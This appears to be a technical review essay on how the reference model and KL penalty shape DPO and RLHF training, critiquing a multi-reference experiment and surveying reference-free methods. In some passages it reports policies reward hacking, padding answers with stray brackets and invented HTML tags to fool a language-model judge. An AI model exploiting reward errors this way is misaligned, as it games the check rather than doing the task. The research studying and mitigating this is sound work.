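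Le and colleagues weight the references separately for each pair, in proportion to the absolute size of each reference's margin, which they treat as its confidence. Wu and Echarghaoui call this statistically unsound because the weights depend on the same labelled pair that the loss then uses. Their objection is not quite right, since the absolute value is the same whichever answer is labelled "chosen". A clearer problem is that a reference gets as much weight when it is confidently wrong as when it is confidently right.

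The original results looked promising. On UltraFeedback, giving a Llama-2 policy a Mistral-based model as its second reference raised accuracy from 69.8% with DPO to 72.9%. With the roles reversed, the gain was smaller, from 72.0% to 73.2%. Le and colleagues found a similar asymmetry on their small datasets and attributed it to Mistral being the stronger model, which treats the reference model as a quality target.

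The way accuracy was measured weakens that explanation. The reported figure is reward accuracy, which is measured relative to each method's own reference. If a policy's margin on a pair is 5, the pair counts as wrong against a reference margin of 8 and right against a mixture margin of 2, so changing the reference can raise the score without changing the policy.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Mistral-based policy scored 53.7% after DPO and 60.5% with Llama and Qwen models as extra references. Those two models scored 23.9% and 21.1% on their own, while the Mistral-based model scored 49.6% before fine-tuning. The policy can hardly have learned its mathematics from them, whatever else produced the gain.

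The benefit nearly vanished for very small policies. A 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama with Mistral as its second reference averaged 39.4% over six benchmarks, against 39.2% with DPO. Le and colleagues list this as a limitation. Wu and Echarghaoui later used a policy half that size, so their experiment was unlikely to show a benefit from larger references.

### Seven references and a small policy

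The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. One of its seven references was a frozen copy of itself. The other six were instruction- or chat-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Yi-1.5-9B and Phi-3-Medium, which has 14 billion parameters.

Every run began from the same model, and every reference was used with the same samples of preference pairs from public datasets. The comparison therefore varies only the reference, a strength few experiments share.

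The pairs came from UltraFeedback and from SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful and harmless answers. For each random seed, Wu and Echarghaoui drew 5,000 pairs for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing, keeping only pairs in which the prompt and either answer fitted within 1,024 tokens. They used three seeds for UltraFeedback and five for SafeRLHF. Each run went through its training pairs once, taking 200 updates on UltraFeedback and 100 on SafeRLHF.

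To save memory, they stored the policy's weights at 4-bit precision and used LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. They used length-normalised DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ and a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ throughout. The score was length-normalised ranking accuracy on the test pairs.

Against the original weighting rule they tested five alternatives, two of which are variants of one idea.

| Rule | What determines a reference's weight | When it changes |
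|---|---|---|
| Validation discrimination | Average size of its margins on the validation pairs | Never |
| Validation accuracy | Its ranking accuracy on the validation pairs | Never |
| Sliding window | Size of its margins on the previous batch | Every update |
| One-hot sliding window | The same, but the top reference takes all the weight | Every update |
| Thompson sampling | How often validation accuracy rose after an update that used it | Every update, one reference at a time |

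Thompson sampling is a standard method for choosing between options with uncertain payoffs. It tries each option in proportion to its chance of being the best, given the results so far. Wu and Echarghaoui expected Thompson sampling to perform best.

They applied most of the rules using both the harmonic mixture and Multi-DPO, which computes a separate DPO loss for each reference and adds the losses with the same weights. Le and colleagues had found Multi-DPO inferior, but in the new experiment it did at least as well as the harmonic mixture nearly everywhere.

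### Single references against mixtures

On SafeRLHF, all five new rules beat the original one, but ordinary DPO with any one of six references beat every mixture. On UltraFeedback, the same six references beat every mixture except validation-accuracy weighting with Multi-DPO, which had a higher average than the single references, though Wu and Echarghaoui describe the statistical significance as modest. Phi-3, the largest reference, was the exception on both datasets and produced the worst single-reference policy.

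Single-reference training also looked steadier. In one SafeRLHF run, test and validation accuracy fell at one or two of ten checkpoints, compared with four or five for the mixtures. Wu and Echarghaoui suggest that several KL terms pull the policy in contradictory directions.

The gradient in Le and colleagues' paper doesn't support this for any single pair. In Multi-DPO, every reference gives a gradient in the same direction, which raises the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The references differ only in the weight they give that direction, and the combined weight is the average of the individual weights. A mixture should therefore fall somewhere between its best and worst members.

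Six of the seven reference models were about equally good, and Phi-3 was poor. Phi-3 also had the largest margins, so the weighting rules based on margin size gave it most of the weight, and their results fell to roughly the level of Phi-3 alone. Weighting by validation accuracy spread the weight more evenly and did best. Much of the evidence against mixtures may therefore be due to including Phi-3, which could be checked by repeating the experiment with only the other six references.

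Some mixtures failed. On UltraFeedback, the gradients under the original rule and the sliding window were no longer valid numbers by the fifth batch. The paper is inconsistent about which rules failed, because a later paragraph includes validation-accuracy weighting, which gave the best result on the same dataset.

In an appendix, Wu and Echarghaoui attribute the failures of the harmonic mixture to long answers. The mixture scores each answer with a soft minimum of the references' log-probabilities, and they argue that the difference between two soft minima is extremely sensitive to tiny changes. But with fixed weights, a weighted soft minimum changes by no more than the largest change in its inputs, and it always lies between the smallest and largest of them. It should stay finite with ordinary per-token log-probabilities, so the failures may come from elsewhere in the code or from the number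 format.

Wu and Echarghaoui may also have run the original method without clipping, which their account of it does not mention. When Le and colleagues tested clipping on a small dataset, with reference models from two families, accuracy was 61% for the mixture with clipping, 45% for the mixture without it and 54% for DPO. Wu and Echarghaoui may have needed clipping less, because their per-token scores differ much less between models than scores for whole answers do, but their comparison with the original method still may not be fair.

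### From similar scores to a claim about coherence

The inference from these results to the role of the reference is roughly as follows. Six references of different sizes and families gave similar final accuracies, so the choice of reference matters little, and the policy isn't absorbing the particular strengths of any of them. The references have fluent, coherent English in common, so coherence must be their contribution. The improvement must then come from the preference pairs.

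The claim about coherence has the least support. Wu and Echarghaoui scored existing answers and generated no text, so they did not measure whether any policy wrote coherently. All seven references were fluent and every run used one, so the results are also consistent with the reference contributing nothing to coherence.

The inference that the fine-tuning signal comes from the preference data relies on ruling out only one other source, the reference model. Every run used the same starting model, so the experiment can't measure that model's contribution. No run altered the labels, reduced the number of pairs or replaced them with pairs from elsewhere. If the reference adds little, the signal comes from the pairs and the starting model together, in proportions that this experiment can't determine.

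The argument first infers from similar scores that the choice of reference model is unimportant, and everything else in it depends on that inference. The inference would hold if the reference models differed substantially in quality, if the training loss allowed those differences to affect the trained model, and if the test could detect the effect, but all three conditions are doubtful.

### How weak the pull was

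The loss is the easiest part of the experiment to check. Wu and Echarghaoui describe $\beta = 0.1$ as following best practice, which is true for ordinary DPO. Le and colleagues used the same value with log-probabilities summed over whole answers. Dividing the log-probabilities by answer length makes the same $\beta$ pull the model much less strongly toward the reference model.

They took length-normalised DPO from Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*. That paper searched $\beta$ values from 0.01 to 0.5 for ordinary DPO and from 1.0 to 3.5 for the normalised version. The seven-reference experiment used a tenth of the smallest value in the normalised range. Other researchers search in a similar range. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) tried 0.01 to 0.3 for ordinary DPO, depending on the model, and 0.3 to 3.0 for SimPO,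 a length-normalised loss with no reference.

With per-token margins, a $\beta$ of 0.1 gives every pair almost the same weight. Replacing a reference model whose margin on a pair is −0.3 with one whose margin is +0.3 has much the same effect as raising the learning rate on that pair by 3%.

Both readings therefore predict similar policies from this loss, and the finding would have been informative only if the policies had differed.

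The reference's weak pull also undermines the claim that it keeps the policy within bounds, because it barely changes the weights.

Ahrabian and colleagues expected the reference to matter in this loss. They point out that it gives each pair its own margin, so training pushes for a larger gap where the reference already has one. They think this could reduce overfitting and make the policy less sensitive to wrong labels, depending on how good the reference and the labels are. Testing this requires a $\beta$ at which the margins affect training, but Wu and Echarghaoui say they lacked the computing power to tune $\beta$ and the learning rate fully.

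### How small a difference the test could detect

Failing to find a difference is informative only if a difference worth having would have shown up. Suppose two policies both have a true accuracy of about 60%. On 1,000 test pairs, the standard error of one measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{1000}} \approx 0.0155$$

or about 1.5 percentage points. Averaging over five seeds reduces this to 0.7 points, and the standard error of the gap between two policies is about 1.4 times as large. The gap must exceed roughly twice that standard error to pass the usual 5% test of significance.

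This treats the two policies' test sets as independent. Comparing the policies on the same pairs instead removes much of the noise, because pairs that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. How much this helps depends on how often exactly one policy is right, and the last column of the table assumes this happens for 10% of pairs.

| Dataset | Test pairs over all seeds | Smallest significant gap, independent test sets | Smallest significant gap, same pairs |
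|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | 5,000 | 1.9 points | 0.9 points |
| UltraFeedback | 3,000 | 2.5 points | 1.1 points |

These figures are optimistic, because an experiment will miss a true gap of exactly this size about half the time. To be detected in 80% of experiments, a gap must be about 1.4 times as large. With independent test sets, that is 2.7 points on SafeRLHF and 3.5 on UltraFeedback.

The table also leaves out the variation from training on different samples. With so few seeds, this variation makes differences between policies hard to detect. If the gap between two policies typically varied by one point from seed to seed, the average gap would have to reach about 1.2 points to be significant with five seeds, and 2.5 points with three.

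Wu and Echarghaoui ask for many more seeds before anyone relies on their conclusions, and the arithmetic supports this, because their experiment could easily have missed a two-point gain. The importance of such a gain depends on how much fine-tuning improves the policy in total. If a short run on 5,000 pairs improved it by five points, a reference that added two more would be well worth having.

### How different the references were

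Wu and Echarghaoui concede that their references were about equally good, and their own tables give an idea of how close they were.

The validation-accuracy rule weights each reference in proportion to its accuracy on the validation pairs. The experiment compared the references' ranking by weight with their ranking by accuracy on the test pairs, using Kendall's rank correlation. This is the share of all possible pairs of references that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation was 0.481 on SafeRLHF and 0.396 on UltraFeedback. Two samples of 1,000 pairs from the same dataset therefore agreed on which of two references was better only 74% and 70% of the time, respectively, where guessing would give 50%.

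Even that probably overstates the differences among the six good references. Phi-3 takes part in 6 of the 21 possible comparisons. If it came last in both samples every time, agreement among the other six was about 64% on SafeRLHF and 58% on UltraFeedback. Differences this hard to measure in the references were unlikely to show up in the policies.

Wu and Echarghaoui also checked directly whether more accurate references produced more accurate policies. On SafeRLHF the correlation was 0.254, with a standard error of 0.101 across seeds. With five seeds, an approximate 95% interval runs from −0.03 to 0.53, which suggests a positive relation but doesn't establish one. On UltraFeedback the correlation was 0.058 with a standard error of 0.312, and with three seeds the interval covers every value a correlation can take. A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the effect, since it could be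 high even if the policies differed by a tenth of a point.

Wu and Echarghaoui use these figures to explain why validation-accuracy weighting was the best mixture. They point out that on SafeRLHF the more accurate references tended to produce more accurate policies. If so, the quality of the reference matters at least a little there, which fits poorly with the paper's conclusion.

Phi-3 shows the same difficulty more clearly. It is fluent and the largest of the seven models, so it should have checked coherence as well as any of them. Wu and Echarghaoui found it the most overconfident and incorrect at ranking the pairs. It was the only reference that was clearly worse at the task, and the policy trained against it was also the worst.

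The validation-discrimination rule's weights, which reflect the size of each reference's margins, show a related pattern. On SafeRLHF, their rank correlation with final policy accuracy was −0.457, so more confident references tended to produce worse policies. Phi-3 alone would account for −0.29 of this if it always had the largest margins and the worst policy. The remainder may reflect a weaker tendency among the other six references. On UltraFeedback, the correlation was −0.301, which Phi-3 alone could explain.

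Phi-3's effect is nonetheless puzzling at such a small $\beta$. To lower a pair's initial weight from 0.5 to 0.4, Phi-3's margin would have to differ from the policy's by about 4 per token, a factor of more than 50 in probability for each token on average. A working model should almost never separate two fluent answers so widely. The code may have scored text with Phi-3 incorrectly, for example by using the wrong prompt format. If so, the Phi-3 result is not evidence about fluent references with poor judgement, and the experiment compares only six references of nearly equal quality. If the margins were genuine, the Phi-3 result is the best evidence in the paper that the choice of reference matters.

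Wu and Echarghaoui name further limits that make it hard to generalise the findings in either direction. The policy was small, it was trained for only one pass over 5,000 pairs, and their own training code lacked some refinements of the standard software. A larger policy, or one trained for longer, could respond differently to its reference model.

### The analogy with ridge regression

Besides the experiment, Wu and Echarghaoui rely on their comparison with ridge regression, which chooses its coefficients $b$ by solving

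$$\min_b\; \|y - Xb\|^2 + \lambda \|b - b_0\|^2, \qquad b_0 = 0$$

Here $y$ contains the outcomes, $X$ contains the predictors, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The reference model corresponds to $b_0$. They add that the version with several targets, each a promising solution, is rare.

Setting $b_0$ to zero suits an analyst who knows nothing about the coefficients beforehand, but an analyst with results from an earlier study can shrink towards those instead. A close equivalent in machine learning is L2-SP, which penalises the squared distance between a network's weights and their pretrained values. People use it when they adapt a network to a new task with little data, because the pretrained values contain useful information.

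A single coefficient shows how much the target can matter. With one standardised predictor, the solution is

$$\hat{b} = \frac{z + \lambda b_0}{1 + \lambda}$$

where $z$ is the estimate from the data alone. Suppose the true coefficient is 5, a small and noisy dataset gives $z = 7$, and an earlier study gave 4.5. With $\lambda = 1$, shrinking towards zero gives 3.5, while shrinking towards the earlier result gives 5.75, which is closer to the truth than either the data alone or the estimate shrunk to zero. With $\lambda = 0.01$ the two answers are 6.93 and 6.98, and the choice of target is irrelevant. The seven-reference experiment resembles the second case, where a good target and a useless one can't be told apart.

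Regressions with several targets may also be rare because they reduce to regressions with one. A sum of squared distances from several targets equals, up to a constant, a single squared distance from their weighted average, so anyone with several promising targets can average them and solve the ordinary problem. Several KL penalties similarly reduce to one penalty towards a geometric mixture. This supports Wu and Echarghaoui's advice that one reference is enough, but it gives no reason to think that any fluent reference will do.

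## What happens when the reference is loosened, replaced or removed?

The claim that the reference keeps a policy's text coherent is the easiest of the three to test, because an experimenter can weaken or remove the reference and read what the policy then writes. When the reward comes from a learned model, reinforcement learning without the reference penalty can produce gibberish. In DPO the damage is smaller and looks different, and some methods produce good text without a reference model.

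### Reinforcement learning without the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the KL penalty. It rewards variety in the policy's answers, it keeps the policy's text within the range where the reward model is accurate, and in their style tasks it had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

One experiment removed the penalty for diverging from the reference model in an artificial task. GPT-2 continued a book excerpt by 24 tokens, and the reward was the log-odds that the text was positive, according to a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. Without the penalty, the policy wrote practically the same line after three unrelated excerpts: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Its mean score was about 8, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of being positive under the classifier.

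A second version replaced the penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many continuations. This also produced gibberish, with the same mean score. The comparison is useful because an entropy bonus is itself a KL penalty towards a particular reference. If there are $N$ possible continuations and $u$ gives each of them the same probability, then

$$H(\pi) = \log N - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, u)$$

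where $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy. Rewarding entropy therefore means penalising distance from a reference that treats random strings and English sentences alike. Such a reference keeps the answers varied, but only a language model as the reference made them readable.

In their main sentiment experiment, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the KL divergence at 10 nats (units based on natural logarithms). If a policy always gives the same answer, its divergence equals minus the log-probability of that answer under the reference. For example, always giving a fluent 24-token sentence with an average log-probability of −1.5 per token would produce a divergence of 36 nats, and always giving gibberish of the same length averaging −10 would produce 240. A limit of 10 nats therefore rules out both policies.

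A coding error later separated fluency from content more cleanly than any of the planned runs. It reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever people disliked, but it also changed the sign of the KL penalty so that training still pulled the policy towards natural language. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The text was still natural English, so the reference had preserved the language without keeping the policy on topic, which is close to the role that Wu and Echarghaoui describe. This was a single unplanned run, but its result agrees with the formula for the optimal policy.

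### Is the penalty more than early stopping?

A policy moves away from its starting point gradually, so a developer might avoid gibberish just by ending the run sooner. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, then trained policies on a smaller model's reward while tracking the large model's reward, which they treated as the true one.

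The true reward first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curve was close to

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. This function peaks when the KL divergence is about 14% of the value at which the whole gain has disappeared, so a developer who watches the true reward has plenty of time to stop.

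When Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty, the curves of true reward against KL divergence overlapped. A stronger penalty made the run settle at a smaller divergence, but a run without a penalty had the same true reward when it reached that divergence. The penalty raised the smaller reward model's score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between apparent and true quality. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments. Every policy had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so in this setting, starting from the fine-tuned model and stopping at the right time had the same benefit as the penalty would have had.

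Gao and colleagues were less confident in this result than in their others because they had seen signs that it depended on the training settings. They also point out that PPO limits each update, which slows the policy's movement away from the starting model, so a run with no explicit penalty was still partly constrained.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits DPO and related methods when win rate replaces true reward, so training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid over-optimisation. Lambert disagrees with Gao and colleagues about the penalty. He writes in his textbook that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL divergence, although the policy may need more training steps to reach that divergence.

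Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained small Qwen 2.5 models with and without the penalty under three kinds of reward. The first was a learned reward model, for which they measured win rate on general instructions. The other two were for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with answers either judged by a second language model or checked by a program. For both, they measured accuracy on test problems. The last column of the table shows their alternative, gradient regularisation, which has no reference model. It penalises large gradients, which steers training towards policies whose reward changes little when their weights change slightly.

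| Source of the reward | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Learned reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Learned reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Language model as judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model as judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
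| Program that checks the answer | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program that checks the answer | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The first three rows conflict with the idea that the penalty is equivalent to early stopping. Ackermann and colleagues stopped all of these runs early, based on win rate during training, and the runs with a penalty still did better. The difference from the earlier result may come from the algorithm. Their algorithm made only one update per batch of answers, so PPO's implicit restraint had no effect and the explicit penalty mattered more. They also searched for the best penalty strength at each model size, which gave the penalised runs extra chances to score well by luck.

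When a language model judged the answers, removing the penalty cut the 1.5B policy's accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%. Policies trained without the penalty had learned to fill their answers with stray brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge scored highly. When a program checked the answers instead, the penalty didn't help the larger policy and lowered the smaller one's accuracy by 8 points. Gibberish rarely ends in the correct number, so the program rarely rewards it even without a penalty.

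Gradient regularisation did best in every row. It contains no information about what good or even grammatical text looks like, yet it protected the policies better than a fluent reference did. In these runs, the reference therefore seems to help mostly by keeping the policy from exploiting errors in the reward, which other techniques can also do.

Ackermann and colleagues also tried replacing the reference during training, by resetting it to a copy of the current policy after a fixed number of updates. In theory this only has the effect of lowering $\beta$. Each round multiplies the optimal policy by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$, so after $i$ rounds it is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{ir/\beta}$, the same as after one round with $\beta/i$. But in practice, when summarising Reddit posts, resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter policy from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed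 $\beta$ came close to that. Two of the other three policies gained 7.9 and 16.1 points, and the third lost half a point. In DPO the same change moved win rates by less than 2 points in either direction. The original reference evidently doesn't have to stay in place for the whole run, although another reward model judged the outputs, and a person might have noticed faults that it missed.

### Weakening the pull in DPO

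In offline DPO the reference never scores the policy's own text, so it influences coherence less directly. Liu and colleagues, in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured this influence by varying $\beta$ and holding everything else fixed. Their main policies were two SFT models, one built on Mistral 7B and the other, Tulu 2, on Llama-2-7B. Each served as its own reference.

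Each UltraFeedback instruction had four answers from different models. The highest-scoring answer was used as the chosen answer, and one of the other three was picked at random as the rejected answer. Liu and colleagues trained for up to three passes through the data and kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on validation pairs. The win rates below are length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2, and the ranking accuracies come from held-out UltraFeedback pairs.

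| β | Mistral win rate | Mistral ranking accuracy | Tulu 2 win rate | Tulu 2 ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | degenerate | 68.0% |

Weakening the pull toward the reference model improved results at first and then made them worse. The best values of $\beta$ were 0.01 and 0.02, well below the 0.1 that earlier projects used with the same models. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model showed a similar but noisier pattern, with its best score at 0.02 and degenerate text at 0.001.

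The paper gives one score per setting and no error bars. With 805 instructions, a win rate near 16% has a standard error of up to 1.3 points, so the order of neighbouring settings means little. The 3.9-point drop at the end of the Mistral column is less likely to be noise, and Tulu 2's collapse is a different kind of failure from a low score.

These results support a limited version of the coherence claim, since a sufficiently weak pull towards the reference ruins the text. The weights on the pairs may explain why. At $\beta = 0.005$, the policy margin has to be about 590 above the reference margin before a pair's weight falls to 0.05, compared with 30 at $\beta = 0.1$, so training keeps pushing the two responses in each pair apart long after the policy has learned what it can from them. In DPO, $\beta$ works rather like a stopping rule for each pair, with progress measured from the reference.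 The loss does not measure whether the policy's own sentences make sense.

Both policies in the table reached their highest ranking accuracy at $\beta = 0.005$, even though Mistral's win rate had fallen at that setting and Tulu 2 could no longer write usable text. A policy can therefore rank 68% of pairs correctly and still be unusable as a chatbot. This is a more severe failure than the one Chen and colleagues found, in which win rate fell while ranking accuracy rose.

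This matters for the experiment with seven references, in which Wu and Echarghaoui measured only length-normalised ranking accuracy. For 100-token answers, their $\beta$ of 0.1 per token corresponds to about 0.001 in ordinary DPO, the value at which Qwen2 degenerated. Their policies may well have stayed fluent, because Wu and Echarghaoui trained them for at most 200 updates, while Liu and colleagues used up to 6,000. But if the policies did degenerate, ranking accuracy could not have revealed it.

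### The token that ends an answer

Liu and colleagues also averaged, for each token in the vocabulary, the difference between its log-probability under the trained policy and under the reference. Most tokens changed little, but a small group changed enormously, and this group grew as $\beta$ shrank. A difference of −10 means the token has become about 22,000 times less probable.

Among the common tokens, the end-of-sequence token, which a model produces to finish its answer, lost the most probability. The loss was greater at smaller $\beta$, and the answers were generally longer. At Mistral's best setting, answers averaged 359 tokens, up from 205 before DPO.

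The penalty in DPO does little to prevent this because it applies to whole answers. In a 300-token answer, a drop of 10 in the log-probability of one token changes the total as much as a drop of 0.033 at every token. A policy can also lose much of its ability to stop without any increase in the loss, because both answers in a pair normally finish with the same end-of-sequence token. If that token becomes less probable by the same factor in both, the policy margin does not change.

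When the pull toward the reference is weak, DPO first produces answers that run on in otherwise normal English, unlike the gibberish in the 2019 experiment. "A check on grammatical coherence" therefore doesn't describe the reference's role here well. Where an answer should end is a matter of form, but it depends on the question and on how much of it the answer has already covered.

### A reference that has not seen the prompt

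If the reference contributes only coherence, a reference that models fluent text without conditioning on the prompt should work as well as the usual one. Liu and colleagues came close to testing this by training the Mistral policy with three versions of the DPO loss that differ only in the reference margin.

The first version has no reference, so the margin is zero for every pair. Liu and colleagues prove that this loss corresponds to reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, which in effect uses the uniform distribution from the 2019 experiment as the reference.

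The second comes from a different definition of reward, the probability of the prompt given the answer. An answer scores well if a reader could guess the question from it. By Bayes' rule,

$$p_\theta(x \mid y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, p(x)}{p_{\mathrm{LM}}(y)}$$

where $p_{\mathrm{LM}}(y)$ is the probability that a fixed language model gives the answer without seeing the prompt. Since $p(x)$ is the same for both answers in a pair, it cancels, and what remains is the DPO loss with $p_{\mathrm{LM}}(y)$ as the reference. Liu and colleagues used the SFT model for this, with the prompt left out. The third version is ordinary DPO, in which the SFT model does see the prompt.

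The policy scored 7.57 before training and 16.25 after ordinary DPO, a gain of 8.68 points. The table shows how much of that gain the other two versions achieved, each at its best value of $\beta$.

| Reference | Best β | Win rate | Share of the gain | Ranking accuracy | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 12.84 | 61% | 69.7% | 744.5 |
| SFT model without the prompt | 0.01 | 13.63 | 70% | 60.2% | 389.3 |
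| SFT model with the prompt | 0.01 | 16.25 | 100% | 60.5% | 359.4 |

Taken at face value, the results fit neither the quality-target reading nor the regulariser-only reading. Most of the gain remains without any reference. A fluent reference model that isn't given the question adds only 0.8 points, although it nearly halves the length of the answers. Giving it the question adds another 2.6 points, which wouldn't happen if the reference only checked grammar.

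The 2.6-point gap is uncertain, however. If the two win rates were independent, it would be about 1.5 standard errors, counting only the noise from sampling instructions. Both policies answered the same instructions, which reduces that noise. But each policy was trained only once, which adds noise, and choosing the best $\beta$ by the final score adds more.

The result is also hard to interpret, because the SFT model without the prompt captures more than grammar but doesn't fully check coherence. Its training taught it what a helpful answer usually looks like. Without the prompt, though, it assigns a low probability to an answer about Somali flatbread even when the user asked for the recipe, and it doesn't penalise a grammatical answer to the wrong question. Anyone who counts staying on topic as part of coherence can attribute the whole 2.6 points to coherence.

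Ordinary DPO has a further advantage in this comparison. Its reference is also the starting model, so all pairs begin with equal weight. Under the other two references, some pairs count for more than others from the first update, for reasons that may have nothing to do with their value. The imbalance is extreme in the version without a reference. At $\beta = 100$, a pair that the policy already ranks correctly by a margin of 0.05 has a weight of only 0.007, while a pair ranked wrongly by the same margin has a weight of 0.993. The updates therefore come almost entirely from pairs in the wrong order, and each pair stops contributing much once its order is right. This is practically training for ranking accuracy, which explains why this version's ranking accuracy is the highest in the table. It also limits how far the policy moves, so even this version has some regularisation. Liu and colleagues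 instead explain the large $\beta$ by saying that higher entropy helps prevent degeneration.

The policy trained without a reference here still wrote coherent text. In the one example that the paper prints, it answers a request for a Somali flatbread recipe in fluent English, with too many toppings and a long farewell. In the 2019 experiment, a policy with the same kind of entropy bonus wrote nonsense. The results probably differ because the policies learned from different text. In 2019, the policy learned by reinforcement learning from text it generated itself, and whatever scored well was reinforced. Here, DPO used answers from UltraFeedback, which all come from competent language models, so there was no nonsense to reinforce.

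### Methods designed to work without a reference

Liu and colleagues took the reference away and put nothing in its place. Other researchers have removed it and made up for the loss. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, divide each answer's log-probability by its length and require the chosen answer to lead by a fixed amount, with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta(y^+) - s_\theta(y^-)\,] - \gamma\big), \qquad s_\theta(y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

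SimPO is a length-normalised form of DPO that replaces the reference margin, which varies from pair to pair, with a constant, $\gamma/\beta$. The settings that worked well were $\beta$ between 2 and 2.5 and $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5, so the constant lies between 0.2 and 0.75 per token. Because it is the same for every pair, it can't contain any information about which answers are better.

SimPO nevertheless did better than DPO on AlpacaEval 2. When training on UltraFeedback started from an SFT version of Mistral 7B, SimPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 21.5%, compared with 15.1% for DPO and 8.4% before preference training. When it started from Mistral's own instruction-tuned model, SimPO reached 32.1% and DPO 26.8%, up from 17.1%. With the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, SimPO reached 44.7% and DPO 40.3%, with answers of almost the same length.

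Replacing the reference margin with a constant did no visible harm, which counts against the quality-target reading, at least when the reference is an ordinary SFT model. The comparison is confounded, though, because SimPO also normalises for length and the DPO baseline doesn't. Meng and colleagues found that this normalisation was crucial. Without it, their policies wrote longer and worse answers, much like the 744-token answers from the reference-free version in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The reference margin in ordinary DPO partly corrects for length, since long answers have low log-probabilities under both models and the difference is less sensitive to length. A method that drops the reference has to make this correction in some other way.

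ORPO, another method without a reference, adds an ordinary supervised fine-tuning term that raises the probability of the chosen answers. CPO and SLiC-HF add similar terms. This stops the policy from widening the margin between chosen and rejected answers merely by making both less probable, which the DPO loss allows. Training on the chosen answers also keeps the policy close to fluent text, so the data replaces the reference as the source of coherence.

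Whether ORPO, which uses no reference model, beats DPO depends on how carefully researchers tune DPO's $\beta$. ORPO scored 14.7 on AlpacaEval 2 in a set-up comparable to that of Liu and colleagues. The published Zephyr model, trained with DPO at $\beta = 0.1$, scored 13.42, but Liu and colleagues obtained 16.25 with DPO at $\beta = 0.01$. Some reports that reference-free methods beat DPO may therefore reflect a DPO baseline held too close to its reference.

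Even without a penalty, SimPO policies stay fairly close to their starting model in KL divergence. Meng and colleagues attribute this to a small learning rate, preference data from many domains, and the general tendency of large language models to learn new things without forgetting old ones. The starting model is already fluent, and training on fluent text with a small learning rate preserves that fluency.

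### Who still uses the penalty

The KL penalty remains standard when the reward is learned. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as typically including a KL penalty towards a reference model, often the SFT model. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) lists preserving fluency, stabilising the results and limiting reward hacking among the usual reasons for the penalty.

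Many developers have dropped the KL penalty on tasks where a program can check the answers. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems with and without the penalty, and found only small differences in accuracy. Without the penalty, a standard algorithm raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 41.5% to 54.0%, and the answers became slightly shorter. Lambert shows a run that started from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model, with no supervised fine-tuning and no penalty. The reward climbed over about a million answers, while the KL divergence from the reference rose and then fluctuated.

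Such runs stay under control partly because the policy learns only from text it has just written. The first answers are fluent because the starting model is, and each update favours some answers over others. Research that Lambert cites found that when several policies would solve a task, reinforcement learning tends to find one near the starting point.

The developers of GLM-5 said they removed the penalty to speed up improvement. Lambert's team tested a small penalty in TMax, a recipe for training models to work in a computer terminal. The penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe left it out. Not all recipes omit the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues cite a 2025 report from the Kimi team as an example of keeping it for stability, though Lambert reports no penalty in the recipes for Kimi K2 and K3.

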